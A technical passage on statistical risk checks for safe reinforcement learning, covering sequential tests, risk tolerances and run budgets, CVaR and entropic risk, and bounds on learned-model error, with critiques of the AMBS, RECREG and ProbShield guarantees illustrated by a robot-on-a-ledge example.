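A risk check does not always need a precise estimate. If half of the first 20 rollouts end in a fall, the learner can reject the action at once. Sequential tests make this kind of early stopping reliable.

The classic version is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose a risk of 1% is acceptable and a risk of 5% is not, and the designer allows a 5% chance of error in each direction. The learner keeps a running total that starts at zero. An unsafe rollout adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.61, and a safe rollout subtracts ln(0.99/0.95), or 0.041. The learner accepts the action when the total falls to −2.94 and rejects it when the total rises to 2.94. It accepts the action if the first 72 rollouts are all safe and rejects it if 3 of the first 48 are unsafe. A fixed-batch test with the same error limits always needs 181 rollouts.

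The test gives no guarantee for risks between the two values. The ledge route's risk of 3.9% is in this gap, and the robot would accept the route about one time in seven. Moving the two values closer together shrinks the gap but makes the test longer.

An ordinary interval is invalid if the learner recalculates it after every rollout and stops as soon as it looks good enough, because the learner gets many chances to stop on a lucky streak. For example, an action with a true risk of 1.5% has about a 1% chance of producing 299 clean rollouts in a single batch. But if the learner applies the rule of 299 clean rollouts and starts counting again after every violation, it will eventually see 299 in a row, after about 6,000 rollouts on average, and wrongly conclude that the risk is below 1%.

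*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mistake in the correctness proofs of several earlier methods. Those methods collected data, computed intervals, and collected more data if the intervals were too wide, but they used the full δ for each set of intervals. One remedy is to divide δ among the rounds. Kueffner and colleagues prefer confidence sequences, which let the learner stop at any time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value, however long the series runs.

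Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. That figure is for estimating the transition probabilities of an unknown system, and it includes the effect of other improvements to the algorithm, so we should not expect the same reduction for a learner that counts unsafe rollouts. The protection against stopping on a lucky streak still applies fully.

### Thousands of checks

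A guarantee for one check weakens when the learner relies on it repeatedly. At the AMBS settings, each check has at most a 0.05% chance, or 1 in 2,000, of missing by more than 9 points. Each AMBS agent trained for 10 million interactions with its game, and over that many checks the bound allows an average of up to 5,000 such misses. The 99.95% confidence in one check therefore doesn't extend to the whole run. A miss doesn't necessarily cause harm, since it may make the learner too cautious, and a risky action may still turn out well.

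The union bound gives a simple correction. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. The designer can therefore be 95% confident in all 10 million checks together by setting δ for each check to 5% divided by 10 million. Because δ enters Hoeffding's formula only through a logarithm, the number of rollouts rises only from 512 to 1,223, with ε still at 9 points.

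This correction needs a known number of checks. Li and Bastani apply the union bound to the time steps of a single simulated recovery, and then to each step that the shield takes. They give no guarantee for a run of unlimited length and point out that their assumptions make one impossible, because an unusually large disturbance can occur at any step. Better estimates would not make such a guarantee possible.

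### Choosing among several actions

The same correction applies when the learner compares several actions at one moment. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeWM*, work it out for a medical planner. Their model generates possible follow-up scans of a liver tumour under different treatments, predicts survival from each scan, and averages the predictions for each treatment. If survival is on a scale from 0 to 1, then with K simulated scans for each of J treatments, all the averages lie within

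√(ln(2J/δ) / (2K))

of their expected values in the model, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The planner compares two treatments and simulates eight scans for each. At 95% confidence, the formula gives an error of up to 0.52, or about 82 weeks on the paper's 156-week scale. The estimated average benefit of the planner's recommendations is 9.6 weeks. The actual sampling error may be far smaller, because the formula ignores how similar the eight predictions are. The planner uses that similarity in a ranking score, the average minus 1.96 standard errors, but Gao and colleagues say this score is not a guarantee that covers both treatments at once.

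With more candidate actions, the number of rollouts needed per action grows slowly, but the total grows quickly. By Hoeffding's bound, estimating one action's risk to within one percentage point takes 18,445 rollouts. Estimating the risks of all 18 actions of an Atari game together to that accuracy takes 32,897 rollouts per action, or about 590,000 in total.

Without such a correction, choosing the action with the lowest estimate favours actions whose risk was underestimated by chance. Suppose the robot can walk the ledge in ten slightly different ways, all with a true risk of 3.9%. It simulates each one 100 times and picks the one with the fewest falls. Each estimate is correct on average, but the lowest of the ten is, on average, below 3.9%.

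| Number of equally risky actions | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one estimate is 2% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 24% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 75% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 94% |
| 18 | 0.9% | 99% |

With ten actions, the robot almost always finds one that seems to have a risk of 2% or less, although all ten have a higher risk. The same effect can occur in latent shielding when it searches for a replacement action.

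One remedy that takes little computation is to simulate the chosen action again and compare only the new estimate with the tolerance. This estimate averages 3.9% again, because the new rollouts don't share the chance errors that made the action's first estimate the lowest. Using more rollouts per action also helps. With 10,000 each, the lowest of the ten estimates averages about 3.6%. Neither remedy reduces error that comes from the model itself.

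### Computing time per decision

The learner has to finish the check before it acts. The computation for one decision is the number of rollouts times the horizon times the computation for one model step. AMBS simulates 512 rollouts of 15 steps, or 7,680 model steps per decision. Using Hoeffding's bound for an error of one percentage point would raise this to about 277,000. A graphics processor can run many rollouts in parallel, but the steps within a rollout must run in sequence. If one model step takes a millisecond, a 15-step rollout takes at least 15 milliseconds, however many processors are used.

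Li and Bastani faced this limit with a shield that used known dynamics instead of a learned model. The shield simulates the backup controller many times, draws a box around the simulated states at each time step, and checks whether the boxes stay clear of danger. Computing time grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error, so halving the error quadruples the time. Doing this before every action took too long, so they computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and used them everywhere, which broke the guarantee. Their experiments used 1,500 simulated trajectories. With that many, for a system with four state variables, their formula guarantees at 95% confidence only that a box contains about 85% of the possible states at its time step. Even with the shortcuts, they judged the method "still too slow for production systems".

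With a fixed amount of computing time, the learner must also choose between running more rollouts and looking further ahead. Looking twice as far ahead leaves time for half as many rollouts, which raises the standard error by about 40% for the same underlying risk. Taking longer to decide also reduces safety, because the state at the start of every rollout goes out of date. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres during a check that lasts a tenth of a second.

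## Choosing the risk tolerance

The check compares its risk estimate with the tolerance Δ. If the estimate for the ledge is 3%, the robot walks when Δ is 5% and takes the slow route when Δ is 2%. Rollouts can't show which tolerance is right, so a designer has to choose it, first for a single decision and then for a run that may contain thousands.

### Absolute and relative tolerances

An absolute tolerance is one fixed limit for every state. Jansen and colleagues used a relative one, which judges an action against the safest action available at that moment. For each action, their shield calculates the lowest probability of a violation that the learner could still achieve afterwards. It allows the action if

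κ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where κ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1. At κ = 1 only the safest actions pass, at κ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, and at κ = 0 every action passes.

The safest action always meets this condition, so the learner always has a permitted action. An absolute tolerance can rule out every action. If a car is skidding and every action carries at least a 30% risk of a collision, a 2% limit rejects them all. Jansen and colleagues considered an absolute limit and warned that it could leave no permitted action or restrict the learner too much. Their version was unusually strict because it assumed that the learner would make the worst possible choices later.

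A backup policy also prevents this deadlock. When AMBS rejects an action, the backup policy acts instead, and AMBS doesn't check that action against Δ. The skidding car therefore still brakes, even though braking carries a 30% risk and the tolerance is 2%. Δ limits the risk that the task policy may add, but the total risk also depends on how good the backup policy is.

The relative rule gives odd results when the safest action is either very dangerous or very safe. In the skid, κ = 0.5 allows an action with a 60% risk. Beside the ledge, the slow route has no risk, so any κ above zero forbids the fast route, even if the chance of falling were one in a million. The rule is also unstable when the risks are estimates. If the slow route had a true risk of 0.1%, about 90% of batches of 100 rollouts would contain no accident on it. Its estimated risk would then be zero, and a single unsafe rollout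 of any other action would rule that action out. Jansen and colleagues avoided this instability by calculating exact probabilities in their model.

They also lower κ slightly to permit more actions when the learner stops making progress, and restore it once progress resumes. The shield keeps all the risks in a table, so changing κ doesn't require recalculating them. Lowering κ helps a robot that an overcautious setting has blocked, but it also permits extra risk in places where the only way forward really is dangerous.

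### A tolerance from the stakes

One way to choose the tolerance is to compare the action's benefit with the harm it risks. Suppose the fast route saves time worth 1 unit and a fall loses 50 units. At a risk of p, walking the ledge gains 1 − 50p units on average. This is zero at p = 1/50, so the break-even risk is 2%. The ledge's true risk is 3.9%, so walking it loses about 1 unit on average, and the robot should take the slow route. If a fall lost only 20 units, the break-even risk would be 5% and walking the ledge would gain about 0.2 units on average.

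The robot uses the model risk of 3.0%, but it would decide correctly in both cases because the true risk of 3.9% is on the same side of each limit. If the loss were 30 units, the break-even risk would be 3.3%, which is between the two, and the robot would walk when it should not.

This calculation compares the ledge with the slow route, so it limits the ledge's extra risk. If the slow route had a 1% risk, the ledge could have a risk of up to 3% before the slow route became the better choice. This limit on the difference between two risks differs from both the absolute rule and the ratio that Jansen and colleagues used. The limit also depends on the gain, and a shortcut worth 0.1 units justifies an extra risk of only 0.2%. A single Δ for all decisions therefore allows too much risk for small gains and too little for large ones.

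A designer who can assign a numerical penalty to a fall could also include it in the reward and let the learner make the trade-off. This works once the policy is fully trained. A risk check is meant for use during training, when the task policy may still propose actions that score poorly under its own reward.

Choosing a risk tolerance is harder when nobody will put a price on the harm. Geibel and Wysotzki object to measuring human lives and a plant's yield on one scale, and their objection applies here as much as it does to penalties in the reward. A price also doesn't show who bears the harm, since the person the robot might fall on gains nothing from the faster delivery. If a fall destroys the robot, the loss includes everything it would have earned and learned later.

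The formula is still useful in reverse, for working out how much harm a given tolerance implies. A tolerance of 0.01% for an action that gains 1 unit implies that the harm is a loss of 10,000 units. Jansen and colleagues mention a 0.5% limit on the probability of a collision as a sensible specification for an autonomous taxi. If that limit covered one journey, it would imply that the harm of a collision is 200 times the gain from the journey, which seems far too low. If it covered the taxi's whole working life, it would be strict.

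### The margin for error

The check accepts an action only if its estimated risk is at most Δ − ε, the tolerance minus the margin. Goodall and Belardinelli justify this rule with a proof. If the estimate is within ε of the true risk, an accepted action's true risk is at most (Δ − ε) + ε = Δ. The margin also makes the check reject some acceptable actions, because only those with a true risk of at most Δ − 2ε are certain to pass. For example, suppose the tolerance is 5%, the margin is 1 percentage point, and the estimates are accurate to within that margin. Actions with risks up to 3% always pass, those above 5% always fail, and those in between pass or fail depending on the error in the estimate.

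A small tolerance Δ requires an even smaller margin. If the margin equals Δ, a batch passes only if none of its rollouts is unsafe, and if the margin is larger, no batch can pass. With Δ at 1% and a margin of 0.5%, Hoeffding's bound requires 73,778 rollouts at 95% confidence.

The published AMBS settings are a tolerance of 10%, a margin of 9 percentage points and 512 rollouts. The check therefore accepts an action if its estimated risk is at most 1%, which means that at most 5 of its 512 rollouts are unsafe. Assuming that AMBS labels every rollout correctly, the binomial distribution gives the probability of acceptance for any model risk.

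| Model risk | Chance that the action passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 59% |
| 2% | 6% |
| 3.0% (the ledge) | 0.2% |
| 5% | less than 1 in a million |

An action with a model risk of 1.1% has an even chance of passing the check, so the nominal tolerance of 10% works in practice like a tolerance of about 1%.

The learner's decisions depend only on the difference between Δ and ε, so a tolerance of 2% with a margin of 1 point would produce the same decisions as the AMBS settings. The separate values matter only for what the designer can claim afterwards, and the Hoeffding bound makes that claim much weaker than it needs to be. With 5 unsafe rollouts out of 512, the exact binomial calculation lets the designer claim with 99.95% confidence that the model risk is below about 3.4%, while the AMBS settings support only a claim that it is below 10%.

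The remaining 6.6 points could serve as an allowance for model error. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem for rollouts from a learned model requires four times as many rollouts as their theorem for the true probabilities. Hoeffding's bound gives the same factor if only half of the margin is available for sampling error. With 512 rollouts, the failure probability under the learned-model theorem is 25% instead of 0.05%. Returning to 0.05% would take about 2,050 rollouts.

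The chances in the table are for a single check. If the backup policy only holds the robot in place while the task policy keeps proposing the same action, every proposal gets a fresh batch of rollouts. An action with a model risk of 2% is then more likely than not to pass within 12 attempts. A designer can prevent this by adding each new batch of rollouts to the earlier ones.

### From one decision to a run

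Small risks add up over a run. If a robot crosses 100 separate ledges and each has a true risk of 1%, the probability that it falls at least once is 63%. The designer may therefore want to start from a run budget B, the highest acceptable probability of any unsafe event over the whole run, and derive the tolerances from it.

The relative rule gives no such limit. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule judges each action as if the learner's later choices were optimal, so a series of bad choices can still make a violation highly likely.

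In RECREG, the decision at time t has its own tolerance Δₜ, and the tolerances add up to no more than B. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this keeps the run within its budget, assuming that the checks are correct, that the backup policy's own risk is below B from every starting state, and that each check covers everything that could go wrong later, not just in the next few steps.

The check accepts an action at time t only if taking that action and then following the backup policy for the rest of the run has a risk below Δₜ. After taking the action, the learner follows the backup policy until the check accepts another action. Each accepted action therefore adds less than its own tolerance to the total risk.

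The proof has a gap because it does not count the steps that the backup policy takes before the check accepts its first action. Suppose the budget is 5% and the robot starts on a wet ramp. The check rejects the first proposal, and the backup policy leaves the ramp with a 4% risk of slipping. The learner can still use almost the whole 5% on accepted actions, which would bring the total risk close to 9% even though every condition of the theorem holds. A safe bound on the total risk is the backup policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the tolerances. In this example, the tolerances can add up to at most 1% if the total risk is to stay within the budget.

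Because the checks rely on sampling, each can fail with its own probability. In Goodall and Belardinelli's version for learned transition probabilities, these failure probabilities also add up over the run.

### Dividing the budget in advance

The simplest approach is to divide the risk budget equally among decisions. A budget of 5% over 1,000 decisions leaves 0.005% for each. By the rule for batches without violations, the learner needs about 60,000 clean rollouts to show with 95% confidence that one decision's risk is within its share, 117 times as many as AMBS uses. To be 95% confident in all 1,000 checks together, it needs about 198,000 clean rollouts per decision.

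Goodall and Belardinelli say equal shares are typically overly conservative. This is because most decisions in a run are harmless and leave their shares unused. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 decisions while crossing the workshop, only 10 of them beside the ledge. Each step there has a 0.4% risk of a slip, 80 times the share of 0.005%, so the check rejects all 10. Yet the risk for the whole walk is only 3.9%, which is within the 5% budget.

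Equal shares also require a known number of decisions. For a run of unlimited length, the tolerances can follow a series whose sum is finite. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest

Δₜ = 6B / (π²(t + 1)²), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

With B = 5%, the tolerance is 3.0% for the first decision, 0.76% for the second and 0.34% for the third. A step along the ledge would pass only as one of the robot's first two decisions. By the thousandth decision, the tolerance has fallen to about 3 in 100 million, and the learner would need almost 100 million clean rollouts to support it. The tolerances add up to no more than the budget however long the run lasts, but each depends on when the decision comes up, not on how much the learner would gain from the risk.

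### Keeping a running budget

A running budget starts at B and decreases as the learner takes risks, so harmless decisions leave it unchanged. It is hard to decide how much to subtract. Subtracting the full risk estimate after each accepted action counts the same danger several times, because the estimates cover overlapping periods of the future.

The ledge shows how large this double counting can be. The half-trained backup policy walks two more steps before it steps back, so each proposed step gives the robot three chances to slip and has a look-ahead risk of 1.2%. Under a budget of 5%, four steps use up 4.8%, and the check rejects the fifth. The real risk of those four steps is only 1.6%. If the robot walked to the end, the ten look-ahead risks would add up to 10.8%, compared with a true risk of 3.9%.

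Goodall and Belardinelli subtract only the immediate risk, the probability that this very step ends in a violation. They also adjust the remainder for the fact that the learner has survived. If the budget is b and the immediate risk is r, this works out as

new budget = (b − r) / (1 − r).

After one step along the ledge, the 5% budget shrinks to (5% − 0.4%) / 0.996, or 4.6%. After ten steps it is 1.1%. At every step, the remaining budget covers the look-ahead risk, so the robot can cross the whole ledge. The robot has a 3.9% risk of falling on the ledge, and if it survives and then uses up the remaining 1.1%, the total risk is exactly 5%.

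The theorem about fixed tolerances does not cover this method, because the successive budgets of 5%, 4.6%, 4.2% and so on add up to far more than 5%. The total risk can also exceed the original budget when an action can lead to states with different levels of danger. Suppose a door is equally likely to open onto a safe corridor or a damaged walkway, and even the most careful behaviour on the walkway has a 10% risk. Opening the door has a look-ahead risk of 5%, so a 5% budget allows it. The immediate risk is zero, so the budget stays at 5%. If the robot finds the safe corridor, it may then take a 5% risk on something else. The total risk is half of 10% plus half of 5%, or 7.5%.

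### Dividing the budget among outcomes

The door example suggests the solution, which is to make the remaining budget depend on where the learner ends up. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method that does this, and later work calls it ProbShield. Every state carries a safety level, the highest probability of a violation still allowed from there. At the start, this level is the run budget. When the learner chooses an action, it also assigns a level to each state that might come next, under two rules:

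1. The average of the new levels, weighted by the probability of each next state, may not exceed the current level.
2. No state may receive a level below its minimal risk, the lowest probability of a violation that any behaviour could achieve from there.

An unsafe state has a minimal risk of 100%, so the first rule already accounts for immediate danger. On the ledge, this gives the same levels as the running budget: 5% at the start, 4.6% after one step and 1.1% after ten. At the door, the levels differ from the running budget's, because the walkway must have at least 10% and the average may not exceed 5%, which leaves 0% for the corridor. If the robot finds the corridor, it must avoid all risk from then on, and the total risk stays at 5%.

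Before the learner starts, the designer has to calculate the minimal risks. The usual algorithm, value iteration, starts from zero and approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early gives estimates that are too low. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues need estimates that are never too low, so they use a variant, interval iteration, which approaches the true risk from both sides, and keep the upper bound.

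They prove that any policy that bases its decisions on the current state and level and obeys the two rules stays within the budget, both during and after training. If the minimal risks are exact, the best policy under these rules is also the best of all policies that respect the budget, whereas equal shares needlessly ruled out the ledge.

This guarantee requires knowing all the transition probabilities that matter for safety, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a strong assumption. They suggest that a future version could learn cautious estimates of these probabilities as it goes. The learner also has to choose a level for every possible next state along with each action, and Goodall and Belardinelli report in *RECREG* that this larger choice is harder to optimise.

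*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) divides a single budget in a similar way while the learner is acting. Its algorithm, RAlph, builds a tree of possible futures and uses linear programming to find the action probabilities with the highest expected reward within the budget. The solution also gives each possible next state's share of the total risk. After the action, RAlph subtracts from the budget the shares of the outcomes that did not occur. At the door, the walkway's share is the whole 5%, so nothing is left if the robot finds the corridor. A learned predictor estimates the risk beyond the edge of the tree. With this predictor, RAlph could handle problems with about 6.5 million states, but it lost the formal guarantee.

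Both methods can choose actions at random, which lets the learner use its full risk budget. With a budget of 2%, the robot could take the ledge with 51% probability and the slow route otherwise. Its overall risk would be 0.51 × 3.9%, or about 2%, and it would get about half the benefit of the fast route. Brázdil and colleagues point out that randomised policies can achieve more under a risk limit than fixed ones. An operator who wants to limit the accident rate of a whole fleet may find this reasonable. But each walk along the ledge still has a 3.9% risk, so randomising does not protect somebody standing below at that moment.

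### Weighing the severity of harm

All these rules treat a scratched wheel and a destroyed robot as the same event if the designer has labelled both unsafe. Suppose a second route crosses rubble, where the robot has a 39% chance of damaging a wheel, which counts as 5 units of damage. On the ledge, it has a 3.9% chance of a fall that counts as 50 units. Measured by the share of unsafe rollouts, the rubble is ten times as risky as the ledge, even though the expected damage is 1.95 units on both routes.

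Expected cost, the sum of each harm multiplied by its probability, is about 2 units on both routes, so a limit on it does not distinguish between them. In *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025) object that a limit on the average gives no protection against rare, severe losses.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst cases. At a level α of 95%, it covers the worst 5% of outcomes. On the ledge, 3.9 of these 5 percentage points are falls, which cost 50 units each, and the other 1.1 are safe walks, which cost nothing. The average is therefore 3.9/5 × 50, or about 39 units. On the rubble, all of the worst 5% are damaged wheels, and the average is 5 units. A simpler measure, value at risk (VaR), is the cost that 95% of outcomes do not exceed. It is zero on the ledge because 96% of walks end without a fall, and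 it would stay zero however much a fall cost.

| Measure | Ledge | Rubble |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 3.9% | 39% |
| Expected cost | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| VaR (95%) | 0 | 5 |
| CVaR (95%) | 39 | 5 |
| Entropic risk (β = 0.1) | 19 | 2.3 |

Zhang and colleagues first define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the VaR, which is correct for smoothly distributed costs. On the ledge, however, the VaR is zero, so that average would include every walk and come to only 2 units. Their second definition, an average over the worst 5% of the distribution, gives 39. They also write in their introduction that lowering α moves the average deeper into the tail, but in their formula raising α does.

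CVaR adds nothing when there is only one kind of harm. If a fall costs 50 units and nothing else can go wrong, limiting the CVaR at 95% to 10 units is the same as tolerating a 1% chance of a fall. CVaR becomes useful when the harms differ in size and someone can say how much worse one is than another.

Zhang and colleagues build CVaR into Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many action sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. Each action's score is its expected reward plus a bonus if the search has rarely tried it, minus a penalty. The penalty depends on how far the estimated CVaR exceeds the remaining budget, and its weight rises while the estimate is over the budget and falls while it is under. After each simulation, the algorithm subtracts the estimated CVaR from the budget. If that estimate covers the rest of the simulated future, the algorithm counts the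 same risk twice, as in the ledge example.

Estimating CVaR takes more simulations than estimating an average because worst cases are rare. For one type of cost, the theorem in Zhang and colleagues' paper requires about 590,000 visits to each point in the search tree to estimate CVaR to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, on a scale where each step costs at most 1. The same formula gives about 1,500 for a plain average, 400 times fewer. The real difference is probably closer to a factor of 20, because only one rollout in 20 falls in the worst 5%. The theorem gives a larger factor because its bound, like Hoeffding's, does not account for the low variance of rare events.

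The entropic risk measure is an alternative without a cut-off. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, define it for a random cost Z as

(1/β) ln E[exp(βZ)],

where E stands for the expected value. When β is close to zero, this is the expected cost, and as β grows, the largest costs count for more. At β = 0.01, the ledge scores 2.5 and the rubble 2.0. At β = 0.1, the scores are 19 and 2.3. Santos and colleagues chose this measure because a planner can calculate it backward one step at a time, as it would an expected cost. According to them, no other risk measure has this property. The disadvantage is that β has no everyday meaning, so it is harder to justify to an operator than "the average cost of the worst 5%". Larger values also slow the estimate down. The error bound for their method contains the factor exp(2βR), where R is the largest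 possible cost, and with β = 0.1 and R = 50 this factor is about 22,000.

None of these measures reflects a harm that does not occur in the rollouts. Suppose the robot also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a fire that costs a million units. The fire adds 10 units to the expected cost and about 200 to the CVaR at 95%, far more than the falls add. But if each batch has 512 rollouts, only about 1 batch in 200 will contain a fire. The other batches will give the same estimates as if a fire were impossible.

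## How errors in the learned model distort the estimate

Suppose the robot has practised beside the ledge, on its safety line, for only 250 steps, and has built its model by counting how often it slipped. The real probability of a slip is still 0.004 per step, so 250 steps contain one slip on average. The actual number varies, so the model risk of the ten-step route varies too.

| Slips in 250 steps | Probability | Estimated chance of a slip per step | Model risk of the route |
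|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.004 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.008 | 7.7% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.012 or more | 11.4% or more |

The true risk is 3.9% in every row. In the first row, the model gives a slip zero probability, so no rollout can contain a fall. After 30,000 clean rollouts, the robot could claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.01%. That bound is correct for the model, but the true risk on the ledge is almost 400 times as high. The estimate's entire error of 3.9 percentage points comes from the model, and none of it from sampling.

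By the rule for clean batches, the 250 steps without a slip rule out only slip probabilities above 1.2% per step, so the route could still have a risk of up to 11.3%. A table of counts replaces this range with a single estimate of zero.

With a tolerance of 2% and no margin, the robot has a 37% chance of accepting a route that it should reject. With a tolerance of 5%, it has a 26% chance of rejecting a route that it could safely take. If it wrongly accepts the route, it keeps walking there until it falls, and it corrects the mistake by adding the fall to its counts. Wrongly rejecting the route can go uncorrected indefinitely, because the robot learns nothing more about the ledge while it takes the slow route.

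### From an error per step to an error in the risk

The usual measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the real ones is the total variation distance. For each possible next state, take the difference between the real probability P and the modelled probability P̂, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|.

This distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ give to the same event. If the real chance of a slip is 0.004 and the modelled chance is 0.003, the distance is 0.001.

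If the distance is at most α at every step, the estimated risk over H steps can be wrong by at most Hα. The proof uses a coupling, in which the real and simulated robots run side by side with shared random numbers. At each step on the ledge, both robots use the same random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The real robot slips if the number is below 0.004, and the simulated robot slips if it is below 0.003. Each robot therefore slips with the correct probability, and their outcomes differ only if the number falls between 0.003 and 0.004, which has a probability of 0.001.

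A similar shared draw exists for any two sets of probabilities, and it separates the robots with a probability equal to the total variation distance. While they are in the same state, they can also share the random numbers that their common policy uses to pick actions. They are therefore still together after H steps with probability at least (1 − α)ᴴ. If they have stayed together, either both have reached an unsafe state or neither has. The two risks can differ only through walks on which the robots part, so

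|p − p_M| ≤ 1 − (1 − α)ᴴ ≤ Hα.

With α = 0.001 and H = 10, the bound is 1 percentage point, and the actual gap on the ledge is 0.97 points. With α = 0.003 and H = 30, the bound is 9 points.

Hα is a good approximation only while it is small. With α = 0.05 and H = 30, it allows an error of 150 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability, while the middle expression gives 79. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, made a similar improvement to the simulation lemma, the standard bound on how far a policy's expected return in a model can differ from its real expected return. Their bound grows less than linearly with the error in the transition probabilities, and they show that it is tight, including its constant factors.

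Risk is easier to predict than return. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the error in the return can grow with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). A prediction error at one step changes the rewards at all later steps, so both the number of possible errors and the effect of each on the return grow with the horizon. The risk estimate counts only the first fall, so its error grows at most in proportion to the horizon H.

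### Whether the published margins cover both errors

The second theorem in Goodall and Belardinelli's AMBS paper requires α to be at most ε/H, which is 0.003 at the published settings of a 9-point margin ε and a 30-step horizon H. At that limit, the coupling bound on model error is Hα, or 9 points, which leaves none of the margin for sampling error. The proof nevertheless uses a bound of Hα/2, or 4.5 points, for model error and assigns the other half of the margin to sampling. The 25% failure probability for 512 rollouts depends on this split.

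The halving is a mistake. The proof compares averages of the learner's state over the H steps. This limits the error in the share of time spent in unsafe states, but the check needs the probability of entering one at any point in those steps. Suppose a robot has a 0.003 probability of falling at each step, and the model omits this hazard. Over 30 steps, the true risk is 8.6% and the model risk is zero. The probability that the robot has already fallen, averaged over the 30 steps, is only 4.5%, and the proof limits the error in this smaller figure.

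The mistake affects the guarantee itself. If the real chance of a slip at each step is 0.005 and the modelled chance is 0.002, the distance is 0.003, which the theorem permits. Over 30 steps, the true risk is 14.0% and the model risk is 5.8%, so a sampling error of 0.9 points is enough to put the estimate outside the theorem's 9-point margin. With 2,050 rollouts, this would happen in about 4% of batches, but the theorem gives a failure probability of 0.05%. Halving the permitted distance to 0.0015 repairs the theorem without extra rollouts.

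Proposition 3 of RECREG repeats the averaging step. Goodall and Belardinelli require a distance of at most ε′/H and accept an action only if its estimated risk is at least ε′ below the tolerance. Their lemma about whole paths bounds the model error only by ε′, but the proof uses ε′/2. The ε′ margin is still just large enough if the learner calculates the model risk exactly. But with rollouts, sampling can add another ε′/2, and the total of 1.5ε′ exceeds the margin.

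A version for continuous states limits the model's error tightly enough, although its proof also builds on the simulation lemma. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence to ε²/(2H²). By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most ε/(2H), which is the halved distance that the 2023 theorem needs.

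However, the new condition is very strict. At the AMBS settings, the divergence may not exceed 0.0000045. If the robot's position after a step follows a bell curve, the predicted centre could differ from the real one by at most 0.3% of a standard deviation. For a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, that is 0.15 millimetres. The condition is also hard to meet for rare events. The model with 3 slips in 1,000 steps has a total variation distance of 0.001, well within the repaired limit of 0.0015, but its divergence is about 34 times too large. A model with no slips has infinite divergence, so the condition would at least exclude the dangerous model in the first row of the table.

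### How much experience the guarantees need

The third AMBS theorem gives the experience that a table of counts needs to bring the distance in one state down to α. The learner must have tried every action that its policy uses there with non-negligible probability at least

(|S|²/α²) × ln(2|A||S|/δ)

times, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. In a grid world where each move can lead to only four squares, Goodall and Belardinelli replace |S| with 4. With four actions, α = 0.003 and δ = 5%, the result is about 11.5 million visits per action. An AMBS agent had 10 million interactions in its entire training. The repaired limit of 0.0015 would quadruple the requirement to 46 million, still for a single state.

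The theorem requires so many visits partly because it requires estimating the probability of each next state separately, to within α/|S|. RECREG uses a single inequality for the whole distance, so the number of visits grows roughly with |S| instead of |S|². In the same example, its formula gives about 1.9 million visits. Goodall and Belardinelli define the distance with the factor ½ but apply a bound for the sum without it, and correcting this would reduce the requirement to about 470,000. With 1,000 possible next states, the AMBS formula requires about 8,500 times as many visits as the RECREG formula.

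RECREG's guarantee requires much more data when the designer divides a run budget among many decisions, because ε′ has to be smaller than each decision's tolerance. With equal shares of 0.005% and a horizon of 30 steps, the formula requires more than 6 trillion visits to every state and action.

The ledge needs far fewer steps, as about 1,700 are enough to estimate the chance of a slip to within 0.003 at 95% confidence. The difference arises partly because the AMBS theorem uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events. The theorems also count every kind of error equally, so an error about which of two safe squares the robot will reach adds to the distance even when it has no effect on the risk.

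The theorems also don't account for errors that cancel. If the model understates the chance of a slip by 0.002 on each of the first five steps and overstates it by 0.002 on each of the last five, the bound on the error is 2 percentage points, but the actual error is almost zero. Finally, the theorems require accuracy in every state, including states that no rollout from the current position will reach. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption strong and suggest that accuracy in the states that matter for safety may be enough. But those states are hard to identify before the learner knows where the dangers are.

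Refining the proof of the step from α to the risk would not help much, since the ledge example almost reaches the bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) draws the same conclusion about the simulation lemma and argues that improvements must come from how the model is trained. It proposes a minimax objective, which minimises a worst-case error instead of an average one.

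### Guarantees for latent models

A learner that works from images predicts latent states, so we cannot compare its predicted probabilities directly with the real ones. The fourth AMBS theorem shows that if the latent state captures everything that past images and actions reveal about the real state, the distance between the real and predicted probabilities of the next real state is no greater than the distance for the next latent state. This holds because processing two sets of probabilities in the same way cannot move them further apart. Training DreamerV3 reduces the distance between the latent state that the model predicts and the one it forms after receiving the next image, which should also make its predictions about the real world more accurate.

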